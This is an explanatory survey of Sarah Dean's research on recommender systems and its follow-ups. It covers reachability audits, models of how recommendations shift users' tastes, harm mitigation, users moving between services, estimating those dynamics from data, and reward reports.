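where sᵢ is the item's predicted score and a larger β means less randomness. In matrix factorization and several other models, the scores are a linear function of the ratings a that the user controls, plus a constant. Maximizing the probability is then the same as minimizing

log Σⱼ exp(βsⱼ(a)) − βsᵢ(a)

The first term is convex and the second is linear, so the whole problem is convex if the set of allowed ratings is also convex, such as all values from 1 to 5. A standard solver can then find the best answer for each pair of user and item.

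For example, suppose a user's old ratings fix the first coordinate of the user's vector at 1, and new ratings can set the second to anything. The user can raise the chance of seeing the item at (0.2, 0.2) to at most about 23 percent with β = 1, and about 0.15 percent with β = 10. Randomness makes the hidden item more likely to appear, but it doesn't give the user more control. If the system chose uniformly at random, the item would appear 25 percent of the time whatever the user did. Curmei and colleagues therefore also measure lift, which is the best achievable probability divided by the probability if the user does nothing strategic.

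They prove that a recommender can make every item reachable without losing accuracy. They add a coordinate to every item vector, chosen to make all the vectors equally long, and set that coordinate to zero for every user. The zeros keep every prediction the same, and the equal lengths put the items on a sphere, so each item is a corner of their convex hull. In the example above, the hidden item becomes (0.2, 0.2, 1.39) and the others become (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, 0). A user who moves to (0, 0, 1) now sees the hidden item first.

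The proof has limits as a design for a real system. It assumes that users control at least one more rating than the original model had dimensions, and that they can give any real number as a rating. It also compares accuracy only before users move. The new coordinate comes from the length of the old vector and contains no information about taste, so predictions may get worse once users move along it.

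### How much the audits show

Curmei and colleagues audited three datasets. MovieLens 1M has 6,040 users and 3,706 films, their LastFM sample has 13,698 users and 20,109 musical artists, and their Microsoft news data has 50,000 users and 247 news subcategories. On MovieLens, they compared matrix factorization with a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts a user's rating of a film from that user's ratings of similar films. For this comparison, they measured a film's availability as the average probability, across users, that it is recommended.

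When users did not act strategically, films with higher average ratings were more available in both models, with rank correlations of 0.87 for matrix factorization and 0.95 for nearest neighbours. When each user did everything possible to see a given film, the correlation fell to 0.57 under matrix factorization but was still 0.94 under nearest neighbours. Curmei and colleagues conclude that the nearest-neighbour model will spread popularity bias regardless of what users do.

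That conclusion is too strong, because users in this test could only rate the next ten films the system suggested. Curmei and colleagues found in another experiment that users of the nearest-neighbour model had much more influence when they could edit randomly chosen past ratings. Whether the bias can be avoided may therefore depend on the interface. The link between the bias and popularity also depends on how popularity is defined. The researchers saw no clear bias when they defined it by the number of ratings, although the films that failed the 2019 test had fewer ratings.

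Low reachability is more informative than high reachability because it means no allowed action in that round would give the user a good chance of seeing the item. High reachability is a poor predictor of what will happen, since the best action may require ten carefully chosen ratings, some of them dishonest, and knowledge of the model's internal parameters. Curmei and colleagues therefore call reachability a necessary but not sufficient condition. Reachability also doesn't distinguish access to a conspiracy video from access to a good documentary.

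The measure is an upper bound for only one round. A film that is out of reach today may come within reach after the user rates a few others, or a reachable film could become unreachable. Dean and colleagues suggest that films the system never recommends will collect fewer ratings, which may make them even harder to reach when the model retrains. Testing that would require following the feedback loop over several rounds, accounting for how users behave and how their preferences change.

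## How the thesis's questions continue in Dean's later research

By early 2022 Dean was an assistant professor at Cornell University, and most of her research on people since then follows the feedback loop over many rounds. Her biographical note in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a policy paper with Thomas Krendl Gilbert, Nathan Lambert and Tom Zick, lists robotics, recommendation systems and developmental economics as her inspirations, roughly the same subjects as the thesis. In the abstract of *User Dynamics in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2024 machine learning conference talk, she places users, content producers and competing services within "the unifying framework of dynamical systems".

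Dean makes one explicit link to her earlier work in a 2024 position paper, where she and her coauthors count the 2018 lending paper among models of how AI systems and people shape each other. The other links between the thesis and this later research are mostly inferences from shared problems and methods, and neither text presents the research as a sequel to the thesis.

### Preferences that move

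The thesis's recommender chapter updates the system's estimate of a user's tastes but does not model how recommendations change the tastes themselves. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, add that effect. As in matrix factorization, a user's rating of an item is the dot product p·q of a preference vector and an item vector, here both of length 1. After each recommendation, the preference becomes

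pₜ + η(pₜ·qₜ)qₜ, rescaled to length 1

where η measures how easily content sways the user. A user who likes the item gives it a positive rating and moves toward it. A user who dislikes it moves away. This is biased assimilation, in which people absorb content that agrees with them and react against content that doesn't. The rule comes from work by Hązła and colleagues on opinion polarization. They showed that when everyone sees the same randomly chosen content, the population almost surely splits between two opposite poles.

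Suppose a user's vector is at 60 degrees to an item's, so the rating is 0.5, and η is 0.1. If the site recommends only that item, the tangent of the angle shrinks by a factor of 1.1 each time. The angle is about 34 degrees after 10 recommendations and 14 degrees after 20, when the rating has reached 0.97. If the user starts at 120 degrees, their vector turns away from the item's and ends up pointing in exactly the opposite direction.

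High ratings are therefore easy to get. In the 60-degree example, the total shortfall from perfect ratings is about 4.5 points, whether the user stays for a hundred rounds or a million. Dean and Morgenstern prove that the total shortfall stays below a constant for any item the user likes at the start. A site that doesn't know which of two opposed items the user likes can try one and switch if the ratings are negative. With noisy ratings, the expected total shortfall grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

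That makes ratings a poor measure of success, since the site can get high ratings by changing its users' tastes. If a site with ten items always shows each person the item closest to their tastes, a million people end up with at most ten different sets of tastes. Dean and Morgenstern call this mode collapse. Unlike polarization, it happens locally, around each item.

Dean and Morgenstern propose a different goal, keeping users' preferences close to where they started. Always showing the closest item fails unless it matches the user exactly, but a random mix of items can work. For example, a site might show two items equally often, one 30 degrees to each side of the user. If the user drifts toward one, the other pulls harder and brings the user back on average. If the items are 60 degrees to each side, the nearer item pulls harder, so any drift grows, and the user's preferences tend to end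 up at right angles to where they started. With two symmetrically placed items, the mix works only if each is within 45 degrees of the user. In general, Dean and Morgenstern can check whether a suitable mix exists by solving a convex problem.

The guarantee assumes that people become less impressionable over time. If η stays constant, random recommendations keep shifting the preference. The constants are also very loose. For the 30-degree mix, if we use the largest value the theorem allows for one unspecified constant, the bound gives no information until the user has received billions of recommendations.

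The site must also know the user's starting tastes, and asking for ratings changes those tastes. Dean and Morgenstern show that noiseless ratings can identify the starting tastes locally if the recommended items span every direction, but they leave the noisy case open. The goal is also debatable, because it treats a user's first recorded tastes as the right ones, even if an earlier recommender shaped them, and counts a new taste as a failure even if the user welcomes it.

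### Reducing harm when tastes drift

Dean worked with a Cornell student and researchers at Meta and Northeastern University on *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024), which studies how a site should choose recommendations when preventing harm is also a goal. In their model, the site never recommends harmful items, but users can ignore its recommendations and find such items elsewhere.

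If users' tastes are fixed, the recommendations they are most likely to click are also the safest, however heavily the site weighs harm. Suppose 10 percent of what a user picks elsewhere is harmful. If the user accepts the site's recommendations 60 percent of the time, the chance of a harmful choice is 4 percent. At 80 percent, it falls to 2 percent. But if users' tastes move toward what they consume, a harmless item that resembles harmful ones can get a click today and make a harmful choice more likely later.

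Chee and colleagues tested this on films from five genres, with the 100 most-rated films and 100 users in each. They counted a film as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated it "Severe" in any category, such as violence or profanity. They estimated taste vectors from real MovieLens ratings, then calculated where tastes would settle under different policies. The site made one recommendation at a time and weighed harm 100 times as heavily as a click. For science fiction, the averages were:

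| Policy | User accepts the recommendation | User makes a harmful choice |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts for changing tastes | 81.2% | 3.7% |
| Assumes fixed tastes | 74.9% | 5.4% |
| Recommends at random | 38.5% | 12.9% |

Chee and colleagues report an improvement of up to 77 percent in their combined score over random recommendations. But the improvement for science fiction is about 37 percent over the policy that assumes fixed tastes.

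They also tried a simpler method that alternates between choosing the best recommendations for the current tastes and recalculating the tastes. They proved that this method can do arbitrarily badly. For fantasy films, though, it did about as well as their own method, with the same 3.4 percent harm rate and slightly more clicks.

The ratings are real, but the speed at which tastes change is an assumption, like the score changes in the lending simulations. The model also excludes cases where the site itself promotes harmful material.

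### Users who change services

The lending model holds each group's membership fixed. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022), by Dean, Curmei, Morgenstern, Lillian Ratliff and Maryam Fazel, models people choosing among several services. Each service retrains on the users it has, and users shift toward services that make fewer errors for them. In a 2023 talk at New York University's MAD Seminar, Dean said that the learning system itself partly causes the resulting changes in the data. In a Pacific Institute for the Mathematical Sciences lecture series, Morgenstern gave the example of a music service that suits people under 18 and so attracts more of them.

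Services can specialize without anyone planning it. In a small example, there are two equally large groups of listeners, one that wants a setting of 0 and one that wants 10, and each service uses the average of what its users want. Service X starts with 60 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second, and service Y has everyone else. X's setting is therefore 4 and Y's is 6, so the first group prefers X and the second prefers Y. If everyone moves to the service they prefer, retraining changes X's setting to 0 and Y's to 10, and both groups get what they want. A single service would have stayed at 5. If there are more groups than services, though, some groups have to share a service with a compromise setting.

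People in real markets don't always switch services. Dean and her coauthors allow for some of this, and in one of their examples a fifth of a population stays with one service regardless of its quality. Dean has continued this line of work in a 2023 paper on the incentives of content creators and a 2025 paper with Haruka Kiyohara and Fan Yao on platforms where participation changes over time, both listed in ML Anthology.

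### Learning how people change

Dean and Morgenstern closed their paper by asking, among other things, how to estimate preference dynamics from data. Sattar, Jedra and Dean (2024), in *Learning Linear Dynamics from Bilinear Observations*, work on a version of that problem and cite shifting preferences under recommendation as one motivation. Their model is

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ

yₜ = uₜᵀCxₜ + zₜ

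For a recommender, x would be the user's hidden preference, u the recommended item and y the rating. The first line is the same as in Part I of the thesis. In the second line, the rating depends on the product of the item and the preference, so the recommendation affects what the rating reveals about the preference as well as changing the preference itself.

For example, suppose all the quantities are single numbers, with A = 0.8, B = 0.1 and C = 1. Without noise, the rating is the current item times (0.1 × the previous item + 0.08 × the one before + 0.064 × the one before that, and so on). Least squares can estimate these weights from a long record of items and ratings. The ratio of the second weight to the first gives A = 0.8. Least squares can't determine B and C separately, because doubling one and halving the other would produce the same ratings, but predicting ratings doesn't require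 their separate values.

Sattar and colleagues prove that with random inputs, the error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the length of the record. The repeated experiments in Part I give the same rate, but here a single continuous run is enough. This matters when the system is a person, because a viewer's state can't be reset between experiments. The team tested the method only on synthetic data from systems with five hidden states and three inputs.

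The estimation tools from Part I carry over to a model that could describe people. The robust controller doesn't, because the paper only covers identifying the system. The method for exploring within hard limits doesn't carry over either, although there would be good reason to set such limits on a site that recommends at random to learn how its users change.

The linear dynamics also rule out biased assimilation, because an item pushes everyone by the same amount regardless of whether they like it. *Finite Sample Identification of Partially Observed Bilinear Dynamical Systems* (2025), by Sattar, Jedra, Fazel and Dean, comes closer to modeling it by letting the input multiply the state in the dynamics too, so the same recommendation could affect two people differently. The paper links explicitly to Part I by citing Dean's earlier work on the linear quadratic regulator.

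### The case for explicit models

Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, argue that researchers should write down how an AI system and its users change each other, in what they call a formal interaction model. The model gives the system and each user an internal state, a rule for updating it and a rule for what others can observe. Each side's outputs are the other's inputs. The user's state has to respond to the system, so a model in which a recommender only improves its estimate of users' fixed tastes doesn't qualify.

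In one of their examples, a viewer's attention becomes half its previous value plus the quality of the latest video, and watch time is quality times attention. If quality is always 1, attention and watch time both settle at 2. If the site then halves the quality, watch time for the next video drops to 1. Attention then declines too, and watch time eventually settles at 0.5. A one-step model would predict a loss of half, but the lasting loss is three quarters.

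Dean and colleagues list four uses for these models: building simulators, monitoring deployed systems by estimating the model's parameters, predicting the effects of a change, and designing interventions. Each use favours a different kind of model. A simulator needs every detail specified, monitoring needs measurable quantities, and prediction benefits from simplicity. For monitoring, they cite a field experiment in Kenya in which Björkegren and colleagues measured what it costs people to manipulate an algorithm's decision. A model that fails such a test is still useful because the failure shows researchers which assumption to change.

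This position is more optimistic than the thesis's, where Dean declined to treat lending and recommendation as control problems. The position paper gives practical advice on difficult measurement and unpredictable people, and it warns that interventions based on exact formulas can fail when the formulas are wrong. Its advice on contested values is more limited. Better metrics may help a site optimize for something other than engagement, but someone still has to decide what the metrics should reward.

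Dean and colleagues also find that research on recommenders has concentrated on predicting and controlling their effects, with little work on monitoring real interactions. That criticism applies to Dean's own papers on preferences. In both the 2022 model of biased assimilation and the 2024 study of harm, the rule for how tastes change is not checked against observed behaviour.

### How others have used the work

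In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2025), Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath explicitly take up the proposal for formal interaction models. They study a recommender that assumes users' tastes are fixed as it learns from their feedback, even though those tastes shift toward what it recommends. They approximate the average behaviour of this random process with a differential equation, then analyze where it settles.

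Under certain conditions, the recommender learns what the population likes despite its wrong assumption. But a recommender that explores less and relies more on its current best guess can polarize its users. This fits Dean and Morgenstern's finding that a random mix can protect the variety of tastes, although the two models differ in how people react to items they dislike. Lankireddy and colleagues also extend their analysis to several users, which they say earlier work had neglected.

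Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026) study related questions about opinions in *On personal recommendations in social networks*. In their model of confirmation bias, a person's response to a recommendation depends on prior beliefs and a sensitivity parameter. When everyone gets the same recommendation, the network can settle in either of two states, with possible unintended consequences. For personal recommendations, they design policies that converge even when the designer is uncertain about people's sensitivity. This resembles applying the robust control in Part I to people, which Dean's own preference papers don't attempt.

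### Documentation and public statements on safety

Dean's work with Gilbert, Lambert and Zick concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward signal. They propose that developers write reward reports, which record what a system is meant to optimize and why, and update them as the system changes. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) develops the format. A report can't settle which values a system should serve, but outsiders can dispute the objective it states. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites the policy paper, but Lambert wrote that book, so the citation isn't evidence of independent adoption.

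Dean's clearest public statement on reliability after the thesis is in the 2024 position paper, where she and her coauthors write that accounting for how users and AI shape one another is necessary for "reliable AI systems with positive societal ramifications". They also suggest that the models could inform public policy where a platform can't fix a problem by changing its algorithm, or has no incentive to.

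In 2024 Dean received an AI2050 fellowship from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization. The programme's page on her fellowship lists it under one of the funder's broad categories, which includes safety, security and robustness. According to the project description on Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* page, Dean will combine control theory with causal inference to anticipate, detect and intervene on problems such as addiction and radicalization, which people have linked to recommenders and chatbots. Causal inference addresses a difficulty that her simulated models avoid. If people who watch extreme videos hold extreme views, the recommendations may have changed their views, or the viewers may have sought out the videos because they already held those views.
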